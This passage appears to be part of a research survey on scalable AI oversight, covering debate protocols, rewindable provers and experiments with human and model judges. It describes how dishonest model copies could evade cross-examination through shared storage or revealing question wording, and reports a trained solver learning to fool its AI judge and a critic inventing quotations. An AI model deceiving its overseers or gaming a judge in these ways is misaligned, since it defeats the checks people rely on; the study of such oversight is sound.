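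A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objects more generally that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, no trained system can play these games optimally. Arguments about optimal play would then not establish that the trained system is safe. Another commenter replies that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as a proof that a learning method would converge given unlimited data is a reason to trust the method more.

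### Rewinding a single prover

A judge who controls the computer running a model can get the effect of separated provers from one prover by rewinding it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines a rewindable interactive proof as one in which the verifier can restore the prover to any earlier state of the conversation and continue from there.

In the formal definition, the prover is a function that takes the claim and a sequence of the verifier's messages and returns a reply. The verifier may query this function on any sequence of messages. Completeness is defined as usual. Soundness means that for a false claim, no such function makes the verifier accept with more than a small probability. This guarantee is weaker than in an ordinary interactive proof because it covers only provers whose replies cannot depend on anything that happened after the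 restored state.

In the eight-clause game, the verifier saves the prover's state and picks a clause at random. It then asks for x, y and z in turn, restoring the saved state before each new question. The prover answers each question without having seen the others, so the three answers come from one fixed table. That table makes one of the eight clauses false, and the verifier picks that clause with probability 1/8. The prover passes 100 rounds with probability less than 0.000002, compared with 0.014 for the two separated provers.

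Guan and colleagues prove that a verifier can check the same problems with one rewindable prover as with several separated ones. The single prover plays each part in turn, and the verifier rewinds it to a state containing only that part's conversation. The soundness error stays the same.

To convert a rewindable proof into a two-prover one, the verifier asks one prover all its questions, then asks the other prover one of them, chosen at random, and rejects if the answers differ. If the rewindable proof has q questions and soundness error ε, the two-prover version has a soundness error of at most 1 − (1 − ε)/q. For the eight clauses, ε is 7/8 and q is 3, which gives 23/24, the same as for two separated provers. Rewinding therefore doesn't enlarge the class, which is still NEXP, but the verifier needs fewer rounds.

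### Replacing the hash

Many practical proof systems start from a protocol in which the prover sends a very long string and the verifier reads a few random places in it. Sending the whole string would be wasteful, but if the verifier asked for only the places it wanted, the prover could adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones. Deployed systems prevent this by making the prover send a hash of the string first.

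With rewinding, the prover computes the string but doesn't send it. The verifier then saves the prover's state and restores it before each question. Even a dishonest prover's possible replies from that state form one fixed string, so it can't cheat more successfully than a prover that had sent the whole string.

The equivalence with separated provers holds relative to every oracle, so rewinding does not remove the limits on checking arbitrary oracle computations. Guan and colleagues therefore restrict their protocol to robust computations, introduced by Chen and colleagues, whose output cannot be changed by a small share of wrong oracle answers. As in earlier protocols for such computations, the verifier checks a random sample of the prover's claimed answers against the oracle. If up to 5% of the answers can change without affecting the output, the theorem uses a sample of 36, which gives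 a soundness error of at most 1/3. The verifier can reduce this error by repeating the protocol.

The protocol needs no cryptography and stops cheating provers even if they have unlimited computing power. Its verifier also does much less work than in Chen and colleagues' protocols of the same strength. With rewinding, the verifier reads the description of the computation once. After that, its work on each new input depends almost entirely on the lengths of the input and output and on how robust the computation is. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the computation.

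### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested how much work their protocol takes on a task based on Irving and colleagues' digit experiment. They trained the same kind of classifier, which guesses a digit from six visible pixels. Theirs was right for 59.4% of random views. It served as the oracle, taking a view and a candidate digit and reporting whether it would guess that digit. The computation queried the oracle on many random views of one image and output whether more than half of the answers were yes.

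They ran the protocol on 50 images with 256 to about 67 million (2²⁶) views each, and kept the soundness error below one in a trillion. In a typical run, about 30% of the oracle's answers could have changed without affecting the result. The next table gives median resource use, with times as multiples of the direct computation time.

| Views | Oracle queries by the verifier | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
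|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

Across all sizes, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, while direct computation made one query per view. The verifier became faster than direct computation at about seven million views. The researchers had computed the classifier's answers beforehand, so both methods only had to look them up. If each query meant running a large model, the verifier would be faster even on much smaller computations.

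But the honest prover must still obtain every oracle answer, which is impossible for millions of human judgements. It could predict them, but the verifier rejects if it finds one mismatch. A prover whose predictions were 99% accurate would pass 76 checks only about 47% of the time, even though a robust computation would give the right output from such predictions. To work with predicted answers, the protocol would have to tolerate some mismatches.

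Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and list several limits. For a simple majority vote, the verifier could estimate the result without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes necessary only when the computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers. They also selected images for which the vote was not close, and drew the views at random instead of letting a debater choose them. Finally, they did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, although restoring a real model means copying its state before every question.

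The prover was an ordinary program that followed the protocol, not a trained model, so the experiment measured the protocol's overhead. The claim that the protocol protects against cheating depends on the theorem.

In a second test, they applied rewinding to Flock, a fast cryptographic system that proves the results of many hash calculations at once. Their prover ran about twice as fast as Flock's, partly because it didn't have to hash its long strings. Flock also has to guard against a cheater who privately tries huge numbers of proofs and sends only one that passes. A prover that the verifier controls gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees any failure, so a lower level of security is enough.

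### What the copies may share

Copies of one model share weights, knowledge and perhaps aims, so they may be able to coordinate without communicating, but in the theory this does not weaken cross-examination. The theory already allows separated provers to agree on anything beforehand, and shared weights are only a very thorough agreement. The copies can all follow one dishonest plan, but each has to answer without knowing what the judge is asking the others.

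The copies must not learn one another's questions during questioning. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover can use outside storage that the verifier does not rewind. In the eight-clause game, a prover could write the first question and its answer to a file. After the verifier restored the prover, it could read the file and keep its answers consistent, and if it also learned the clause, it would never fail.

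For a deployed AI system, such storage could be a shared folder, a web page, a database or a long-term memory feature. A developer who trained the model on its first answer before asking the next question would also give it a memory, in its weights. The judge therefore has to control everything the prover can write to and later read. This is easiest when the developer runs the model without tools, and much harder when an agent needs the internet to do its job.

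The wording of a judge's question can also reveal what the judge is checking. In the eight-clause game, the verifier asks for x in the same words whichever clause it has picked. If it asked "Given that y = 0 and z = 1, what is x?", the prover could work out what answer it needed. In an ordinary debate, asking whether "the iceberg" includes the air suggests which objection is coming. Differently worded questions are also separate entries in the prover's table, so the answers need not match. A judge has to use the same wording for different purposes, or recognise when two differently worded answers conflict.

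Even perfect isolation does little to expose a self-consistent lie. If every copy of the dishonest consultant on "The Cool War" left out the invoice, the judge could question a hundred of them separately without finding a contradiction. Copies that share an honest misreading of the story would also agree. Agreement between separated copies is therefore strong evidence only when a false answer would force them to contradict each other or fail a check the judge can make.

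### The arrangements side by side

Most of these arrangements differ in two properties from game theory: perfect information, which means a player sees every earlier move, and perfect recall, which means a player remembers everything it has seen. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, start from the fact that two-player games with perfect information and polynomial length correspond to PSPACE. Feigenbaum (1998) uses both properties in a survey of complexity classes as games. Private questions remove perfect information, as in the refereed games that reach EXP. Separated copies with a common aim are like one player without perfect recall, who must answer each question after forgetting the others.

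| Arrangement | Class without an oracle | Class with an oracle | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover, written proof or foreseeable questions | NP | NP | Nothing about the prover |
| One prover, random questions | PSPACE | Less than PSPACE for a random oracle | A verifier that evaluates polynomials exactly |
| Public debate | PSPACE | PSPACE | Optimal play by the side that is right |
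| Competing provers, private questions | EXP | The proof doesn't carry over, since it uses polynomials | Optimal play by the side that is right, and private channels |
| Separated provers who may collude | NEXP | Less than NEXP for a random oracle | No communication once the questions start, and a verifier that evaluates polynomials |
| One rewindable prover | NEXP | The same as for separated provers, with cheap checks for robust computations | A verifier that restores everything the prover can write to |
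| Debate with cross-examination | At least NEXP | At least NEXP | Optimal play by the side that is right, and isolated copies |

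## What changes when the provers have limited computing power

The complexity class results for debate assume that the side that is right plays perfectly. If P and PSPACE differ, no trained system can do this on large problems. On small problems, a machine can play perfectly. If Alice and Bob make 20 moves each in the game over a formula, there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) ways to play, and a computer can search them all. With 100 moves each, there are 2²⁰⁰, which is too many to search.

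It is enough for the debater who is right to find its winning replies with little computation in the debates the overseer sets. Neither debater has to play every possible game perfectly. Refereed delegation already has this property, because the honest server wins by running the program. The property is harder to achieve when the computation depends on human judgement.

### An honest side that needs only polynomial time

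In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras define a debate protocol in which each debater must have an honest strategy that runs in polynomial time. Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. When the answer is yes, Alice's honest strategy must win more than half the time against every possible Bob, including one with unlimited computing power. When the answer is no, Bob's honest strategy must do the same against every possible Alice.

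Suppose answering the question takes a million steps, some of which involve asking a person something. As in the debates where the judge reads only a few bits, Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob names one that he says is wrong. Alice predicts the answers people would give, and the judge asks a person only if Bob disputes one of these predictions.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because she must commit to a million short entries and Bob can check each one separately. Bob does about as much work as he would if he did the computation himself. The judge needs at most one human judgement, however long the computation is.

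During training, the debaters rely on predictions of human judgement, and only the judge's question goes to a real person. Once the model is in use, the debate runs without people, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

### Human judgements that vary

People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also consider an oracle that answers yes to each question with some fixed probability. One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw, and readers may disagree about whether a given study has one.

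Alice now claims that the whole computation would output yes with probability at least 2/3. The debate produces one random run of the computation, bit by bit:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. For instance, she says that 75% of readers would call a particular study flawed.
2. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
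3. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed.
4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability.

Neither copy can control the bits, because neither sees the other's number and the sum is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is.

If Bob never stops the debate, the judge takes the last bit as the verdict. If he does, the judge asks many people the disputed question and compares their answers with Alice's figure. Alice loses if the difference is too large and wins otherwise.

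### A fixed number of judgements can still be huge

A dishonest Alice can shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. How much she gains depends on how sensitive the computation is to these shifts, which the Lipschitz constant K measures. If the probability of a yes changes by at most δ for every question, the probability that the computation outputs yes changes by at most Kδ.

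A computation that picks one of 1,000 questions at random and outputs the answer has K = 1. A computation that outputs yes only if all 1,000 answers are yes is much more sensitive. Lowering each answer's probability of being yes from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability that the computation outputs yes from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 632. In general, K can be as large as the number of steps.

The number of people the judge has to ask depends on K. With d = 150K, rounded up, the judge collects 192d² log 100 answers, and Alice loses if her figure is off by 1/(4d) or more. For K = 1, taking the logarithm as natural, this is

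192 × 150² × log 100 ≈ 19.9 million answers.

At two minutes per answer, that is about 330 years of full-time work. The figure is the same for a thousand-step computation as for a quadrillion-step one, but it grows with the square of K, so K = 10 would require about two billion answers. The theorem also guarantees the honest side only a 3/5 probability of winning. Reducing the chance of error to 1% takes a majority vote over about 130 debates, any of which may end in a dispute.

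The researchers also proved the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, with different constants, and recommend trusting those instead. But much of the computation comes from the required precision, which for K = 1 is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. Measuring a probability near one half that precisely, with 99% confidence, takes about 600,000 answers however the theorem is proved.

The debaters need similar precision. If Alice says 75% when the true share is 75.3%, she is likely to lose a dispute, even if she was trying to be accurate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that they may be overestimating how well AI systems can predict people, and they leave the case where debaters can make only approximate predictions as an open problem.

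### Flaws that nobody can find

In doubly efficient debate, Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps a person could judge. An AI system may reach its answer by shortcuts that people can't follow, and spelling them out could take far too long. A companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, therefore considers a recursive debate, in which Alice writes out in full only the steps Bob disputes.

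Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full version has a million steps. In the recursive debate, Alice writes the first 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands that one into 1,000 more, so she writes 2,000 steps in total. With a third level of steps, she would write 3,000, and the full version would have a billion.

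This saving depends on Bob knowing which step to dispute. Suppose exactly one of Alice's 1,000 short steps is false and neither debater can tell which. If Bob picks one at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. To be certain of finding it, he has to expand all 1,000, which brings the work back to a million steps. With the third level, he has to guess right twice, so his chance is one in a million.

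Barnes described this difficulty in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note that it arose by itself in earlier experiments and illustrate it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two different primes of about 1,024 bits each, and suppose Alice claims x is prime. She argues that no number from 2 to √x divides it. She splits this range in half, makes the same claim about each half, and continues this way with whichever half Bob disputes.

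Only one number in the range divides x, and Bob has to choose correctly, about 1,024 times in a row, which half of the remaining range contains it. Both debaters can quickly learn that x is not prime by running the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of winning is about 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.

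In this example, the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test and ignore Alice's argument. The problem is serious when the debaters know a claim is false for reasons the judge cannot check. The judge can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

Limiting Alice's computing power too doesn't solve the problem, because she can divide a range into intervals without knowing where the factor is, whereas Bob has to find it. Two equally able debaters can therefore still face tasks of very different difficulty, and Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't hold in this case.

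The companion post proposes that Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument depends on. He would give her a related problem constructed so that he already knows the answer. In the prime number example, he could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask her which interval contains a factor of the product. If she can't answer, Bob has little reason to trust her confidence about the original intervals. According to the post, this approach works in some cases and fails in others.

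### Estimating instead of accusing

In the prover-estimator debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, tries to exploit his errors.

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random bit drawn with that probability.
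2. Alice bets that Bob's current probability is too high or too low, or does not bet, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice's bet pays the difference between his old probability for the claim and the one his new figures imply. If she bet in the wrong direction, she pays the difference instead.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
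5. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice's bet pays the difference between that judgement and Bob's probability.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice's argument requires ten subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and nobody knows which. Bob can defeat the argument without locating the flaw by giving the whole argument a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%. These probabilities are consistent because he gives weight only to cases in which exactly one subclaim is false. If Alice claims that the argument is sound, she earns nothing in the first step. If she then bets that some subclaim's probability should be above 90% and a person judges that subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she breaks even on average.

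A dishonest Bob can use the same figures against an argument whose ten subclaims are all true. An honest Alice can then gain only 0.1 by betting on one of them. If that subclaim rests on ten others, Bob can rate each of those at 99%, and her gain falls to 0.01. After six levels, her gain is a millionth, which is too small for training to pick up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, even if the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because making one of them wrong at random gives each a 10% chance of error and always overturns the conclusion. A majority vote in which two thirds of the studies support a drug has ρ = 4, however many studies there are, because a quarter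 of the supporting studies must be wrong to overturn it.

The first version of the proof, in a 2025 preprint, mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

For an argument with d levels, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so Alice gains more by catching Bob late than she could have lost earlier. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by how often her answers are right, so lying lowers her earnings. Only the first guarantee requires stability, so an unstable argument may lose even if it is true and gains nothing if it is false.

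The guarantee against lying has several weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so Alice may get away with a lie on a particular one. Which Bob succeeds depends on Alice's strategy, so training has to let him adapt to her. The proof constructs him by a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that he exists but not how to find him. The bound on his size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the bound is useless for a vote over 99 studies.

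### Limiting how much can depend on one mistake

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes these weaknesses with a protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion depends too much on a few of her answers, in which case she loses, or draw one subclaim at random and continue the debate on it. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining claim.

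Suppose Alice says a majority of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption. If she says 66 do but fewer than half actually do, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are wrong, and have at least about a 26% chance of picking a wrong one.

| What Alice says about the 99 papers | Wrong answers needed for a false conclusion | Chance that Bob picks one | Sensitivity |
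|---|---|---|---|
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 support it, and a majority is enough | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 support it, and all are needed | 1 | 1% | 99 |

If the rules allow a sensitivity of up to 4, Alice loses at once in the last three cases, even if every answer she gave is true.

The measure in the last column is fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to study how many parts of an untrusted proof a verifier has to read. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more. In every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion, the weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets these conditions. For the 66 papers, each supporting answer gets a weight of 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

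Bob also uses the weights to choose among Alice's answers, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her wrong answers would change it, so the wrong answers' weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all her answers add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

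With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times raises that chance to 99%, and each debate requires at most one human judgement. If each claim breaks into 99 subclaims, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at its lowest level.

Li and colleagues show that this sensitivity is the same quantity as the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Their guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The robust computations for which a lone prover needs only a few checks are closely related, since a rule that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers has sensitivity at most 1/ε.

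They also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Consider an argument with d levels, where every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the lowest level are all different. Even if the judge and an honest Bob work together, see the whole argument and question Alice as they like, they need at least 0.98ρ^d queries about human judgement to be right 99% of the time. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000. Doubly efficient debate needs only one human judgement, but this doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound also counts Bob's own predictions and Bob checks the entire argument himself in that protocol.

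The protocol is "instance optimal" because this limit applies to each particular argument, not just the hardest ones. The limit would no longer apply if Bob knew something about the oracle that he hadn't learned by querying it, such as which kinds of paper tend to be wrong. Li and colleagues suggest looking for better protocols by dropping the black-box assumption or using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

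### When the judge can play the opponent

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob calculates weights and draws random numbers. A judge with a trusted program can do both, at least when the rule for combining subclaims is simple enough. This turns the debate into a one-prover protocol with random checks, in which the judge questions Alice alone and catches her just as often.

Chiesa and colleagues prove a general version of this in an appendix. They show that any debate whose honest opponent runs in polynomial time can be turned into an interactive proof with one prover and the same guarantees. The verifier runs the honest opponent internally, passes its messages to the prover, and then makes the decision the judge would have made. An honest prover still wins because it beats every opponent, including this one, and a dishonest prover still loses because the honest opponent beats every dishonest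 prover.

The new verifier makes both the judge's queries and the opponent's. In a debate about a document with a million passages, the opponent predicts the judge's verdict on every passage and the judge reads only one. A judge who also does the opponent's work has to read the whole document, which is possible in polynomial time but may take far too long in practice.

Relative to a random oracle, debate can decide problems that no single prover can prove to a polynomial-time verifier. Chiesa and colleagues' result implies that every such problem needs an honest opponent who takes more than polynomial time. The objection about perfect play therefore applies directly to the gap between debate and a single prover. With debaters of realistic ability, a second prover does not enlarge the class of problems that a polynomial-time judge can decide, but it can still reduce the judge's work.

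A second prover is therefore useful only if the judge can't do that prover's work, or if doing it would take the judge too much computation. The judges of "The Cool War" could not have found the invoice themselves, as the opponent did, because they weren't allowed to read the story. A client who hires two cloud servers could run the program without them, but hires them to avoid that computation.

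If a human judge had a model that reliably predicted its verdicts and took little computing power to run, it could run the model over all million passages and would need no opponent. A trained AI opponent also predicts those verdicts, but the judge doesn't have to trust it, because the judge reads the passage the opponent names and gives the verdict itself. If that passage is fine, Alice wins, so the opponent's mistakes can never defeat a sound document. They can let a flawed document through when the opponent names a passage that is fine instead of a flawed one.

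## What experiments with human and model judges show

The theorems about debate and interactive proofs assume provers that play well and judges that suit the problem. Experiments put real people and language models in these roles, so they can't confirm or refute a theorem. They can show whether debate and questioning help for the reasons the theory gives, which lead to four predictions:

1. Debate should have its biggest lead over consultancy where one error decides the question and the judge can cheaply check an error that an opponent names. An equally big lead on questions where the judge can check nothing would count against this.
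2. Debate's lead should shrink where the judge can already check the answer alone, and where neither side can point to evidence. The prediction fails if judges gain just as much from an opponent who spots no more errors than they do.
3. Questions should help a judge who faces one system only if the system can't predict them and the judge can check the answers. The prediction fails if ordinary conversation is enough to raise accuracy.
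4. Questioning isolated copies should expose lies that one continuous conversation hides. The prediction fails if isolated copies contradict each other no more often than a single system contradicts itself.

### Evidence the judge cannot see

The 2018 digit game suits debate well because the players can't lie about the pixels they reveal. The classifier that acted as judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random lit pixels, while the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to a false digit first.

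These figures aren't directly comparable, because the classifier chose among ten digits when it worked alone but only two in the debate. Without commitment, it again chose among all ten, and the honest player's 74.4% was 15 points higher than the classifier's accuracy on random pixels.

The liar's successes with 8s and 9s fit the prediction about named errors. The players could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest player defending a 5 against an 8 couldn't point to the dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

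The digit game did not test consultancy, but Michael and colleagues compared it with debate, using 19 people who took turns as experts and judges. Judges chose the right answer after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a significant difference. They were unlikely to have known the answers beforehand, since in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

The causes of the judges' mistakes also match the theory. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

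When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. This result is compatible with the theory, because a debater that doesn't find the decisive passage can't show it to the judge. But Michael and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at deceiving people as a consultant, or that they hadn't worked enough on its prompt.

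The comparison was not perfectly controlled either. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, when the participants had more practice, which if anything should have favoured consultancy.

Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-text comparison in 2024 with language models as experts. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. *Confirmation bias* summarises work from the same year in which consultancy showed the opposite pattern. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and their accuracy fell.

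Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy*, went further and trained the experts. Training debaters made judges more accurate, but training consultants did not. This is expected from the theory, because a better debater is also better at exposing the other side's errors, whereas a consultant has no opponent to expose its errors.

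### Tasks the judge can see

An opponent has less to add when the judge sees the whole problem. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in 2024 on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate still beat consultancy, but it was little better than letting the judge answer alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when an opponent is useful on such tasks. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

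The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the solution itself, with consultancies listed first and debates second.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Debate's lead over consultancy | Judge checks for itself |
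|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 points (p < 0.001) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 points (p < 0.01) | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 points (p < 0.01) | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 points (p = 0.23) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) | 67%, 53% |

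These results contradict a simple version of the second prediction, that weaker judges always gain more. The judge that could solve the most problems on its own gained from debate, while two judges that solved fewer did not. Debate helped in the pairings where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could by reading only the solution. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic had no clear advantage.

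The judges in those two pairings also stopped checking, and summarised the critic's objection as testimony when they should have tested it. In the other three pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic typically gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which a program fails. This is the best direct evidence that debate is useful because the critic names specific errors.

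Elasky and colleagues identified this condition from only five pairings and call it a hypothesis. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions to the judge, the lead in the first row of the table fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) varied the judge's ability within a single experiment. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts replace human ratings. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and gave a verdict. In debate, the judge also read a criticism by the same model, which received a higher reward for its criticism when the judge rejected the solution.

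The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers. After the peak, the lone solver learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell, while with a critic it held steady. These figures measure the solver's answers, whereas most of the other experiments measure the judge's verdicts. Unlike a judge in a consultancy, the baseline judge asked no questions, so it was in the position of someone reading a written proof.

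The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. This judge became more reliable when it saw a criticism, and more reliable still when the solver could reply. The reply had added nothing for the normal judge. The exchange therefore helped most when the judge was least able to check alone, as the theory predicts. With the weakened judge, however, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

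The results on mathematics problems may also understate what a critic can do. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. Pointing out an error therefore doesn't prove the answer wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem to be sure.

### Claims people already have opinions about

Two experiments with human judges used claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Across 448 debate sessions, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference in final accuracy is significant (p < 0.01). Each person judged nearly nine debates on average, so the sessions weren't independent.

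In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each human judge only one session. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and had no hidden text to quote from.

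Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate judges started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages imply 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With those sample sizes, a 95% interval for the difference in final accuracy runs from about −6 to +24 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that judges are more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

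The next table compares these results with those of Michael and colleagues. In the last row, the judge is Claude Sonnet 4 with no instructions about what to believe.

| Experiment | Judge | Subject | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Hidden stories | 74% | 84% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | COVID-19 claims | 60.0% | 70.1% |
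| Carro and colleagues | People | Little-known technologies | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Little-known technologies | 76.6% | 78.9% |

In all three experiments with people, debate finished nine or ten points ahead. The theory predicts a bigger lead for the hidden stories, where software certified the evidence, than for the technologies, where the judges saw only what the debaters wrote. The similar leads are only weak evidence against this prediction, because the experiments also differed in their judges, debaters and questions. The judges may also have been able to check some arguments about technologies against what they already knew. A proper test would give similar judges the same questions with and without certified quotations.

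Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before it read anything, and it became less accurate after debate and after consultancy. This supports the prediction that an opponent adds little when the judge can already answer alone. Of the five proprietary models Carro and colleagues tested without instructed beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after debate, from 84.9% to 90.4%. They ran consultancy with only Claude Sonnet 4, so the other models' results compare debate with no help.

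When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, to hold a true or a false belief about the subject, consultancy corrected more false beliefs than debate did but also overturned more true ones. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% for judges with true beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% for judges with false beliefs. After debate, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% for judges with false beliefs.

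### Other explanations for debate's lead

Unlike consultancy, debate has an opponent who can point out errors, and it also lets the judge hear a case for each answer. Arnesen and colleagues tested how much hearing both cases matters with a double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultancy for each answer and neither consultant replies to the other. According to *Confirmation bias*, this was the strongest of their baselines, which suggests that hearing both cases accounts for some of debate's advantage.

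This is compatible with the theory. The invoice settled the debate about "The Cool War", and a consultant defending the right answer could have quoted it without reading the other side's case. A reply matters more when the debater has to see an argument to find what is wrong with it, as when a critic tests a particular program. Elasky and colleagues found that all of debate's gain came from the critic's opening statement, not from later rebuttals. But the critic had already read the solution, so the opening statement was itself a reply.

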